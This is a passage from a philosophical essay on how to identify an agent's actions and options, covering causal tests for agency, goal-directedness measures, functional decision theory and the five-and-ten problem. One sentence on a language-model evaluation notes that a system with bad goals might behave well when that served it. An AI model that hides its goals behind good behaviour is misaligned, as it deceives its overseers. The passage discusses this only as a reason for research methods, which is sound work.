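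This would also help distinguish a good reason from a phobia like that of Lehrer's man. Someone who would never normally put her hand in a fire might do it to rescue a child, whereas a man with a severe enough phobia would not take a red sweet no matter what depended on it. If he would take it to save a life, it seems fair to say that taking it was an option, though one he was strongly averse to.

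Davidson's climber is a harder case because his grip responds to its effects, although he does not let go intentionally. If he had known that letting go would not rid him of the other man's weight, the thought of letting go would not have unnerved him, and he would have held on. To exclude this case, we could require the behaviour to change in the direction that serves the agent's ends, much as Peacocke and Bishop wanted movements to be sensitive to the content of intentions. The climber might not meet this requirement, because if he could have shed the weight only by gripping harder, the thought of shedding it might still have made his hand open.

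The test needs only a modest sense of "could". In a blog post about agency and causation, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues write that an agent must be able to choose between options, but that its decision can have causes and other people may be able to predict it. It is enough that the decision could go one way or another, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls having degrees of freedom. In a causal model, this means that the variable has more than one value. Whether a man turns on his sprinkler and whether it rains are both variables with two values. They differ because he would water less if his grass needed less water, while the rain would fall anyway.

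### The correctness theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the right answer for a causal game, which is a causal model with labels showing which variables are actions, which are utilities, and which agent each belongs to. They make five assumptions:

1. Causal paths from each agent's action variables to its own utility variables connect them all into a single group, which contains at least one of each and doesn't overlap with any other agent's group.
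2. After any intervention on the mechanisms, every agent does what is best for it in every situation, given what the other agents do.
3. If several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order.
4. Only action variables have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing into them.
5. An experimenter can intervene on a variable's mechanism to make the variable any deterministic function of its direct causes.

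The theorem is that if a causal game meets these assumptions, the procedure recovers its graph exactly, including all the labels.

The proof that the procedure finds every action variable starts with an action variable D and follows a causal path from it to one of the agent's utility variables. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the agent gets 1 if it sets D to 1 and 0 if it sets D to 0. The agent then sets D to 1, by assumption 2. If the experimenter reverses the last step, the agent sets D to 0. If she cuts D off from its effects, both settings are equally good, and assumption 3 prevents the agent from switching. A terminal arrow therefore points into M(D).

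That argument derives a new result from the idea that agents choose what is best for them. But the theorem also implies that the procedure never labels an outcome variable as an action variable, and for this the proof relies simply on assumption 4. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that without that assumption, the procedure may label variables as actions when they are not.

The theorem would be circular as a definition of action, because it starts with a true model in which the action variables are already labeled and assumes that no other variable behaves as they do. The paper also explains that a causal game has no equation for an action variable because a decision-maker is "free to choose" how to set it, which brings back the language of free will.

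The edge test itself doesn't have this problem, because an experimenter can apply it without knowing which variables are actions. She changes some mechanisms and records whether others respond. The theorem shows that her results will match the labels in an idealised game, but it doesn't establish whether she should trust a positive result in a system that nobody has labelled. Kenton (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, says that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", and the choice of variables can change the answer.

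Kenton and colleagues describe two cases in which assumption 1 fails. In one, a robot that helps a human has the same utility variable as she does. The procedure finds the right action variables but assigns them all to a single agent. For the same reason, the procedure might attribute moving an umbrella to its owner when her butler moved it.

In the other case, the first agent's act affects only the second agent's utility, so the first agent can benefit only through the second agent's response to her decision rule. Someone who threatens to retaliate may be in this position, since carrying out the threat would not benefit her. The procedure wrongly classifies the first agent's act as an outcome variable.

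A negative result can also be misleading if the system did not detect the change. The firm will not change its price if it does not know that its customers have changed, so the experimenter has to make each change detectable to the system. Kenton and colleagues say that the mouse must be "aware" of the change, but they explain that it could become aware by learning from repeated trials, which avoids assuming that it has a mind. But if a system fails to adapt, the experimenter may not know whether it can't adapt or just needs more trials.

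### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

The rock in the pipe is not an agent under this definition, because no change to the pipe would change the rock. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent either. Its output changes with the temperature, but its rule, which is to switch the heater on when the room is cold, stays the same. If someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold and make the room colder.

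The thermostat's designers, though, would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore does adapt, and counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The policy is usually frozen after training, so it will not adapt if its outputs start to have different effects. The policy is therefore not generally an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

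Critics brought up spinal reflexes in an online discussion of the paper *Discovering Agents*. One of its authors replied that human reflexes would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so a reflex reflects an "agentic decision by evolution". The author hoped to distinguish systems that merely inherit their agency from "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

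This reply is consistent, but it means that almost any useful feature of an animal can be an action variable if we include the animal's evolution. The thickness of a species' fur would have been different if thick fur had not kept its ancestors warm. We can still say that the patient whose knee the doctor taps has not acted, as long as we apply the test to the patient and not to her evolutionary history.

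Which variables count as actions therefore depends on how long we give the system to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. A person puts on a coat when she notices the cold, whereas a species may take thousands of years to evolve warmer fur. For decision theory, the relevant period is presumably the one in which the agent could use advice.

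### Which variables are mechanisms

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object that the earlier paper, which MacDermott also co-wrote, never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. The same fact can be modelled as an ordinary variable or as a mechanism variable. Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it. If the cheese's position is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, "go towards the cheese" is a single fixed rule and the procedure finds no agent. If the position is a mechanism variable, the mouse's rule changes with it and the procedure finds an agent.

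The same problem arises for a language model whose weights no longer change. If someone tells it that the heater now cools the room, it may work out that it should switch the heater off. The model is not an agent if we treat its weights as its rule, because they have not changed, but it may be one if we treat the plan it forms during the conversation as its rule, because that plan has adapted.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a definition that favours the second description. Under this definition, an agent generates its policies, so a program with a fixed policy is not an agent, but a system that remembers earlier conversations, chooses its actions as it goes and adjusts to feedback is. However, the definition includes the set of actions available to the agent, so it assumes we can already identify those actions.

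In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues derive the division between mechanisms and ordinary variables for situations that repeat. Suppose a program repeatedly picks a slot machine and receives a payout. The chance of a payout in round 1 affects what the program wins, which affects its rule for picking a machine in round 2. If we leave the picks and payouts of round 1 out of the model, an arrow runs directly from the chance of a payout to the program's rule. The mechanisms are then whatever persists from one round to the next, and the ordinary variables are whatever happens within a round.

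This answers the objection for the mouse and the slot machines, where the rounds are clear, but it is less convincing for people. A commenter in *discovering agents* points out that someone who reflects on what she is doing can change her policy in response to a single event. What happens in a round is then not cleanly separate from what persists through it.

### The intentional stance

Kenton and colleagues took the idea of an agent as a system that is "moved by reasons" from Dennett. Two of Dennett's three strategies for predicting behaviour matter here. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do using the laws of physics and what we know about how it is made. From the intentional stance, we treat it as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We are justified in attributing them to a system if doing so helps us predict it.

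Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by listing how it responds to each input, or as an agent, by specifying a goal that it pursues more or less reliably. If both kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

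In the general version, shorter descriptions have a higher prior probability, so a system looks like an agent when its goal is simpler to describe than its responses. "It wants to reach the ground" describes a falling stone poorly because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat's goal and its responses are about equally simple to describe.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depended on its last move and on which of six kinds of cell was in front of it, so about 10¹⁴ devices were possible. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the method classified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. The method still classified it as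 an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. When it moved at random for 100 steps, the probability that it was a device was 92%.

Kenton and colleagues object that the method works only on complicated behaviour. If a mouse makes a single choice between left and right, no description of its goal can be shorter than a description of what it did. They also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify something as an agent when it is optimal by accident, like the rock in the pipe. The rock may not be the best example, since its behaviour as a device has a very short description, "it stays where it is". But the objection applies to a complicated machine that happens to produce good results and would keep doing the same thing if the results became bad.

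The two approaches disagree about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Its policy network, which suggests moves, is a fixed function with a huge number of weights. Orseau and colleagues say there is strong reason to take the intentional stance toward it, because describing it as wanting to win is far simpler than listing its weights. Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen network is not in general an agent without its training process. If someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the network would presumably keep making the moves that used to win.

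Neither Dennett's stance nor the calculation based on it identifies a system's actions. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, and call the outputs actions if the system is an agent. Ohmura and colleagues add that predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't explain what causes that behaviour, and that different observers may attribute different beliefs and desires. The edge test is better in this respect because its results depend on what happens when someone intervenes, not only on which description an observer finds useful.

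### Measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues return to prediction and do without mechanism variables. The modeller picks a candidate action variable D and a utility function, and considers a family of policies that pursue that utility with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

MEG = max E[log π(D | direct causes of D) − log(1/n)]

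where π ranges over the policies in the family, n is the number of values of D, and E is an average over what the system actually does. The score measures how much better we can predict D by assuming that it serves the goal than by guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because knowing about the cheese is just as useful for predicting that mouse's choices.

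A system can score higher when its goal is harder to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach it. In a simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 21.4 when it was two squares long.

This measure comes in degrees, and the modeller no longer has to decide which variables are mechanisms. But it loses the main advantage of the edge test. Suppose a model allows the rock in the pipe to be either of two sizes, but the rock is certain to be the size that blocks the pipe. The goal of blocking the pipe predicts the rock's size perfectly, so that variable gets the maximum score, even though it would not change if the pipe were wider. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure may not carry over to new circumstances, and suggest applying it to what a system does under interventions.

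The score also depends on which goals the modeller considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. To avoid this, the modeller has to consider only goals about the effects of D, not D itself, which is easy only if she already knows where the action ends and its effects begin.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If there is no cheese, a mouse that wants some may wander just like a mouse that doesn't. Even if there is cheese, it is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If two mice compete for the same piece, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures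 only how well a formal model fits a system.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any utility it can't affect, so the case without cheese is not a serious problem for them. A score of 0 means there is no evidence of the goal, not that the mouse doesn't have it. The question of which goal the mouse has is harder, but the edge test can partly answer it. An experimenter could replace the cheese with other food and see whether the mouse's habits change.

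Other recent work uses interventions to study systems that adapt. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes how to work out the probabilities in a causal model from an agent's choices, by mixing two interventions in different proportions and finding the proportion at which the agent's best choice switches. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) starts with two interacting systems and doesn't assume that either is the agent. It uses randomised interventions to measure how each affects the other, then looks for agency in features such as how lopsided, persistent and selective these effects are. An observer still has to draw the boundary between the two systems.

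Two studies of language models try to separate a system's goals from its abilities and its outward behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates what a model can do from its performance on subtasks, then measures how far it uses those abilities on a larger task. A model that can measure carefully but doesn't do so on the larger task gets a low score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines the model's internal representations, partly because a system with bad goals might behave well when that served them. In both studies, the researchers had already identified the system's actions, so the results can help to show what a system is trying to do, but not which of its variables are actions.

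## Actions as the outputs of the agent's computation

An experimenter can apply the edge test without knowing how a system works, by watching whether its behaviour changes. If we can see how the system arrives at its behaviour, we can find its options more directly by looking for the alternatives it compares.

### "Could" as a label in a search

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) challenges readers to explain what it means that someone could have left a toddler in a burning orphanage, without using "could", "possible", "choose", "free", "able" or similar words. His answer starts with early planning programs. The programmer gives such a program a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions that each turn one state into another. The program keeps a list of the states it has found a way to reach. If it starts in San Jose, and one drive leads from there to San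 Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, then San Francisco and Berkeley both go on the list. Once the goal is on the list, the program has a plan.

Yudkowsky thinks that human brains keep a similar list, and that "I can get there" is how it feels when a place is on it. Most things get onto the list because an action would lead to them. For example, a person can break a window because she can throw a rock and the rock would break it. The actions themselves are on the list from the start, because otherwise there would be nothing to search through.

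This suggests a definition. An alternative is an option for a system if

1. the system considers it, meaning that it represents the alternative and works out a score for it, and
2. the system would carry it out if that score were the highest.

Suppose a chess program has three legal moves and scores them by looking a few turns ahead. The knight move gets 0.4, the bishop move 0.1 and the queen move −3. The program is deterministic, so it will play the knight move every time it runs from this position. The queen move is still an option because the program scored it and would have played it if the score had been 0.5. An engineer could check this by changing the stored score and seeing which move the program plays.

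The definition also classifies the earlier cases well. The cook compares three things to do with the egg and would do whichever he ranked highest. He may think about whether the egg is good, and strongly prefer that it is, but his preference doesn't make it good. The man whose arm was paralysed overnight considers switching off the alarm, but ranking that option highest doesn't move his arm. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target, but it doesn't compare turning the heater on with leaving it off.

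Yudkowsky's account resembles the conditional analysis of ability, since he says that the key phrase is "if I wanted". It answers the regress problem for that analysis because whether someone can choose an alternative depends on whether his brain scores it. If Lehrer's man imagines taking a red sweet and recoils, taking it is an option with a very low score, but it isn't an option if his phobia stops him from even considering it.

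A drawback of this definition is that people never have options they have overlooked. Suppose a driver pays for parking because it never occurs to her to look for a free space round the corner. Parking in the free space then wasn't one of her options, and a friend who says "you could have parked for free" is wrong. We could say the friend means that a better search would have found the space, but then we need to decide how much better the search may be.

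Davidson's climber also remains a problem. If he ranks letting go highest, and this unnerves him so much that his hand opens, the case seems to meet both conditions. In a chess program, we know which part of the memory is supposed to determine the move, but nobody has identified the corresponding part of the climber's brain.

### Determinism and the need to compare

Yudkowsky accepts that someone who will never want to jump off a cliff can truthfully say both "I could jump" and "it is physically impossible that I will jump", because the first is about what her decision procedure considers and the second is about what it will output. He warns against confusing this "could" with the "could" that expresses uncertainty, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time". Many people can truthfully say that, even though they could not have a heart attack any time they wanted.

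Like Miao, Yudkowsky points out that a deterministic procedure may have to compare several alternatives to find the one it will output. The computer scientist John McCarthy took a similar view in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), which describes a deterministic mechanism that uses a non-deterministic theory to generate its choices. He thought people feel they have free will partly because they can observe in themselves the stage at which they have identified the choices.

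Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts*, asks when anyone would want to build a system that works this way. Suppose a designer is building an agent called Joe. If she knows nothing about Joe's world, the best design might be a bundle of wires that happens to have good physical effects. But if Joe's wiring affects the results only through his policy, she can put any computation inside him, including the one she would have used herself to work out what he should do.

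With unlimited time, a designer could work out the best policy beforehand and store it, instead of having the agent compare alternatives. Comparing alternatives is useful when computation is limited. A chess program that waits for its opponent's move can analyze just the current position, whereas a designer who plans everything in advance has to cover every position. Salamon adds that this reasoning fails if the computation has other important effects. For example, if the heat from Joe's circuits mattered as much as what he did, a different design might be better.

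### The output of a function as the action variable

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an option. The theory's action variable is the output of that function, not the movement of the agent's body.

If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both show 7336 because they compute the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of a player computes the player's decision function, so the forecast and the choice both depend on that function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. It requires more than correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors match, but one would still be pink if the other had been green.

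In Pearl's notation, they write the two theories as follows:

Causal: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(ACT = a)]

Functional: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is the utility of the outcome, P is the agent's credences, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. ACT is a physical event, while FDT(P, G, x) is the decision function's output for those inputs. Changing that output changes everything that depends on it, including the predictor's forecast, so functional decision theorists take one box in Newcomb's problem. Salamon compares this placement of the action variable with two others in *Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*.

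The function has to refer to its own output. It can do this without circularity because a program can contain a name for a value it hasn't yet computed, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. The theory therefore gives an agent a way to pick out its own decision from everything else in its model. It doesn't define the agent's options, though, because Yudkowsky and Soares take as given the set of actions that the variable *a* ranges over. Yudkowsky's earlier account of "could" might supply that set.

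### Impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares object that causal decision theorists rely on scenarios they know can't happen. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is never wrong, and a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and finds only $1,000. If we ask her what would have happened had she taken only the opaque box, she holds its contents fixed and answers that she would have left with nothing, which would require a perfect predictor to have made a mistake.

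They think this leads to bad decisions, and give the example of a man who knows that Death has perfectly predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. Someone offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. If he lets the coin decide, Death can't predict where he will go, and he has a 50% chance of surviving. He values survival at $1,000,000, so the coin is worth far more than $1 to him. But suppose he is 60% confident he will stay in Damascus, and so 60% confident that Death will be there. If he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, he calculates that going to Aleppo gives him a 60% chance of survival. He therefore refuses the coin, although he knows that without it he will certainly die.

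Gary Drescher similarly objected that Pearl's formalism models free will rather than mechanical choice, because intervening on an act disconnects it from the mechanism that produces it. Yudkowsky and Soares list Drescher's earlier work among the forerunners of their theory.

A causal decision theorist can reply that an intervention doesn't have to be something that could really happen. Woodward allows us to ask what would follow if the moon's pull changed and nothing else did. Yudkowsky and Soares can't object in principle, since they compare their own hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper. They can only object that the man ignores a connection he knows will hold. He can answer that he ignores it because his choice doesn't cause Death's prediction, but then the disagreement is again about what should count in evaluating an option.

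Determinism raises a related problem even without predictors. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara explains that if the laws of nature are deterministic, the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that had you chosen differently, either the laws would have been broken or the distant past would have been different. A demon who would destroy the universe if anything ever broke a law of physics shouldn't affect anyone's decisions, because nothing ever will break one. But an agent who imagines each alternative as a small violation of physical law would have to imagine the demon destroying the universe in response.

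Gallow (2022) notes in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* that when we hold fixed whatever a choice doesn't cause, it seems that both the laws would have held and the past would have been the same. A theory that allowed both would remove this problem for causal decision theory, but not the disagreement about predictors.

### The five-and-ten problem

Functional decision theory requires an even stranger supposition. If a function returns "one box" for certain inputs, that is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returns "both boxes" for the same inputs is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Researchers call such a scenario a logical counterfactual, and philosophers call a conditional that begins with such a supposition a counterpossible.

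Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about what would change if the agent's function returned something else, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They assume that the agent already has a graph showing these changes. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though supposing this may be contradictory. But those mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent that can read its own program may be able to prove what it will do.

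Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses one approach based on graphical models and another based on proof search. The five-and-ten problem shows how proof search can go wrong.

An agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows the rules and its own program. The program searches for a proof of any sentence of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If the program finds such a proof within a long time limit, the agent takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. This looks safe, since $10 is more than $5.

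Now let S be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing". In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is automatically true whenever P is false. Logicians call this the material conditional. The trouble arises as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent's search finds a proof of S.
2. According to S, taking $5 brings more money, so the agent takes $5.
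3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take $10, so the second half is automatically true as well.
4. So if the search finds a proof of S, then S is true. The agent can prove this, because it knows its own program.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. The agent can therefore prove S. With a long enough search it finds the proof, and it takes $5.

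Everything the agent has proved is true. Because it never takes $10, the statements "if it takes $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes $10, it gets a million" are both true in the logician's sense of "if". The agent's mistake is to use this kind of "if" to compare its options.

Evidential decision theory has a simpler version of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who is certain that she will take $1 instead of $100. She can't calculate the expected value of taking $100, because the usual formula for conditional probability would require her to divide by zero, so she takes the $1.

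### Repairs and what they cost

We could prevent the agent from ever being certain of what it will do, perhaps by having it occasionally act at random. But it may then draw the wrong conclusion from its random acts. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, someone chooses between $1 and $100. A cosmic ray very occasionally reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she believes that she nearly always takes the $1, she will think that taking the $100 means a ray has hit her and that she will lose $900 overall. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes the $1, which makes her belief about herself correct.

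Another fix is to program the agent to immediately take any action it proves it won't take. If its logic is consistent, it will then never find such a proof. The argument above fails because the agent can no longer get from "I have a proof of S" to "I will take $5" without assuming that its logic is consistent, which it can't prove. The rule is odd, though, because it depends on the agent being ready to act for no good reason. Suppose a troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it only because of this rule. Using Löb's theorem again, the agent can prove that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it doesn't cross, even though the troll wouldn't have blown up the bridge if the agent had crossed for a sensible reason.

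A more radical response is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and to accept only facts about what it does and then observes. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can use material conditionals to compare the possibilities it hasn't ruled out. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* also argues that deliberation needs nothing stronger. Material conditionals work well for an agent that can't work out its own choice in advance, but the five-and-ten problem returns for one that can. They also make it hard to judge whether somebody else chose well, because an observer who knows that the agent took $5 can truly assert any material conditional that begins "if it took $10".

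We could instead treat conditional credences as basic, rather than calculating them from unconditional ones. The agent could then have a credence about what follows from taking $10 even when it is certain that it won't take the $10. This avoids dividing by zero, but we would need some other way to decide what these credences should be.

Another approach keeps counterfactuals and lets the program vary. Suppose a robot reads its source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it runs a copy of A and finds that A always outputs X in that situation. On this approach, if the robot had taken Y, it would have had some other program, B, and would have read B instead of A, so the counterfactual contains no contradiction. The action variable is the robot's whole policy, and its source code is an outcome variable that depends on that policy.

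If actions are the outputs of the agent's computation, then what a robot read earlier depends on what it does later, and so does what its programmers wrote. The imagined scenarios may also be too different from reality to be useful. Suppose the robot has learned from long experience that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To consider going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite that experience. Perhaps people build such programs mainly in worlds where going right pays $100, in which case the robot will expect $100, go right and get $5. A defender of this definition can reply that it is even stranger to imagine a program that always maximises its winnings and still goes right. That seems true, but the robot only needs to know how much it would get by going right.

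In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most people don't face the problem. "The function I run" can name a particular function, whose output could not have been different. It can also describe whichever function the agent happens to run, in which case the output could have been different because the agent could have run another function. In the same way, there could have been seven planets instead of eight, even though the number eight could not have been seven. Kocurek thinks the second reading gives functional decision theorists the recommendations they want in the standard problems. It also suits people, who rarely know which function they run.

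The contradiction appears only for an agent that is sure it would run the same function whatever the output. Software that can read its own code may be like this, and functional decision theory was originally meant for such software. For these cases, Kocurek suggests understanding an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. Someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 = 7337 would be imagining a slightly different use of "+". This could also answer Schwarz's worry that in an impossible scenario a statement and its negation might both have probability 1. The agent's "not" can change meaning while the theorist's stays the same, so the theorist's rules of probability still hold. But we would still have to decide which changes of meaning are reasonable, which Kocurek says depends on context.

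These problems affect how an agent evaluates its options more than how we identify those options. When the engineer changes the score of the queen move and the chess program plays it, she has changed the computer's memory without making a function return two different values for the same input. We can therefore define an option using ordinary facts about causes, even if nobody works out how to reason about logical counterfactuals.

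### Which computation a physical system runs

The engineer needs to know which numbers in the memory are scores. This is easy for a program she wrote herself but harder for a brain or an unfamiliar machine. In the discussion below Salamon's outline, one commenter argues that even a planet has options. Physicists can derive its orbit by comparing many possible paths and finding the one that gives a certain quantity an extreme value, so perhaps the planet "prefers" that path. Another commenter replies that we have to look at what happens inside the system, and that a planet isn't doing anything we could interpret as evaluating alternatives.

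This reply assumes that we can tell which computations something is running. A rock constantly exchanges heat and electrons with its surroundings. With a sufficiently complicated code, we could match its successive states to the steps of a chess program, and the rock would seem to be choosing between a knight move and a queen move. The commenters' best answer is that such a code has to grow with every step because it contains the whole computation, so a description of the rock as a chess player is always longer than a description of it as a rock.

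That seems enough to exclude rocks, and the engineer's test also helps, since heating the rock to "raise the score" of the queen move would not produce the move that the old code predicts. But less extreme cases remain open. Suppose twins reason through exactly the same steps, but a fault in one twin's nerves makes her press the left button whenever the other presses the right. They run the same function if we describe the output as a signal in the brain, but different functions if we describe it as the button pressed. A functional decision theorist has to know which description to use, because it determines whether she can infer what one twin will do from the other's output, and whether the two will match.

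Yudkowsky and Soares say that they refer to a function shared by several agents only to simplify their explanation, and they take no position on what kind of thing a computation is. A commenter on Salamon's post about Pearl argues that we don't need the shared function. When two plants look alike, we compare them with each other rather than saying that both are copies of an ideal plant. Likewise, we could compare what happens in the predictor's head with what happens in the player's. This avoids a mysterious object, but someone has to decide which similarities matter. There is also no general method for telling whether two programs always give the same outputs.

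### Systems that do not search

The definition is also difficult to apply to systems that respond without comparing alternatives. A chess program that looks up a single stored move for each position in an enormous table could play exactly the same games as a program that searches. But it never compares moves, so under the definition it has no options. This is arguably the right result, since the table's designer did all the choosing, but it means that nobody can tell whether a player has options by watching the games.

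People often behave more like the table. The woman who catches a cricket ball as she comes through the door has no time to compare catching it with ducking. If an agent's options must be ones she has represented and scored, catching the ball was not one of her options, even though she did it.

We could count the practice and evolution that gave her the habit, but then, as with the edge test, we would have to count the thermostat's designers too. Or we could say that a system "considers" any output it would give in some other circumstances, but that includes the thermostat as well as the catch. A functional decision theorist might not mind, because a lookup table and a thermostat compute functions just as a searching program does. But if all three compute functions, computing a function isn't what distinguishes the things that choose.

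## How the choice of action variable changes the advice

Davidson identifies actions with movements, Hedden identifies options with decisions, and Yudkowsky and Soares mark the output of a computation as the action. These proposals usually lead to the same advice. When the cook settles on the saucer, his brain's procedure returns "saucer", he forms an intention, and his hand moves, so it makes no difference which of these we mark as his action. The choice does matter if something he cares about depends on one of them and not on the others, as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem.

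### Three places to put the action

Salamon compares three models of the player that all use Pearl's rule of intervening on the action variable and calculating the expected payoff. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether the player takes one box or both.

If the action is the player's movement, the graph has arrows from the movement to the payoff, from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and from the contents to the payoff. No path of arrows leads from the movement to the prediction, so setting the movement doesn't change her credence p that the million is there. Taking only the opaque box has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both gains her $1,000 whatever the predictor forecast, and the predictor's 99% accuracy is not used in the calculation.

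We could instead mark the player's inner make-up, meaning the physical circuitry that connects her senses to her muscles. One arrow now leads from the circuitry to the movement and another from the circuitry to the prediction, because the predictor scanned her brain. The prediction determines the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the movement together determine the payoff. Setting the circuitry to the kind that takes one box, or to the kind that takes both, gives

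One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

If the action is the output of the player's algorithm, the output replaces the circuitry in the graph, which keeps the same shape. An arrow leads from the output to the prediction because the predictor worked out what the algorithm would return. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she should take one box.

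Salamon notes that the advice can also depend on whether we treat a player's circuitry or her output as the action. Suppose two strangers sit in separate rooms, and each can either take $1 or have $3 sent to the other. If a player's action is her circuitry, she should take the dollar, because her circuitry doesn't affect what the stranger does. If her action is the output of an algorithm that she thinks they both run, she should send the money, because the stranger will then send it too and she will get $3 instead of $1.

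The advice also depends on how the predictor works. A commenter on Salamon's post imagines a predictor who bases the prediction on the colour of a dot on the player's forehead. If neither the player's circuitry nor her algorithm affects the dot, taking both boxes is the better choice in all three models.

People can agree about the causes and still disagree about which variable to mark as the action. One graph can contain the algorithm, the circuitry and the movement, with an arrow from each to the next. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) draws a similar graph using mechanism variables. In that graph, how the predictor forecasts depends on the player's decision rule, so there is no need for a separate variable for her predisposition. Intervening on her decision rule changes both her decision and the prediction, while intervening on her decision leaves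 the prediction unchanged.

Choosing which variable counts as the action is separate from choosing between causal and evidential decision theory. In Transparent Newcomb, the player can see whether the million is there before she chooses, and the predictor supplies it only if it forecasts that she would leave the $1,000 on seeing it. If her action is what she does after seeing the million, both theories recommend taking both boxes, since she will then certainly get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If her action is her rule for responding to what she sees, leaving the $1,000 whenever the million is there is worth about $990,000, while always taking both boxes is worth $11,000.

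Nothing in physics requires us to mark the movement as the action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that a graph with a single node for the agent's action is a simplification, because an accurate description would show the action arising from transistors or neurons.

But if we mark the circuitry, we mark something the predictor scanned before the player reached the boxes. The player could in principle ask to see the scan, so her circuitry at that time looks like a fixture in Price's terms. The output of an algorithm avoids this problem because it is a mathematical fact with no date, but not all the arrows leading from it are ordinary causal arrows. Marking the output instead of the movement therefore changes both which variable we set and what we count as depending on it.

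### Spohn's early decision

Spohn defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for decades. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one. He adds a variable for the player's decision situation, which consists of her intention and the beliefs and desires that lead to it.

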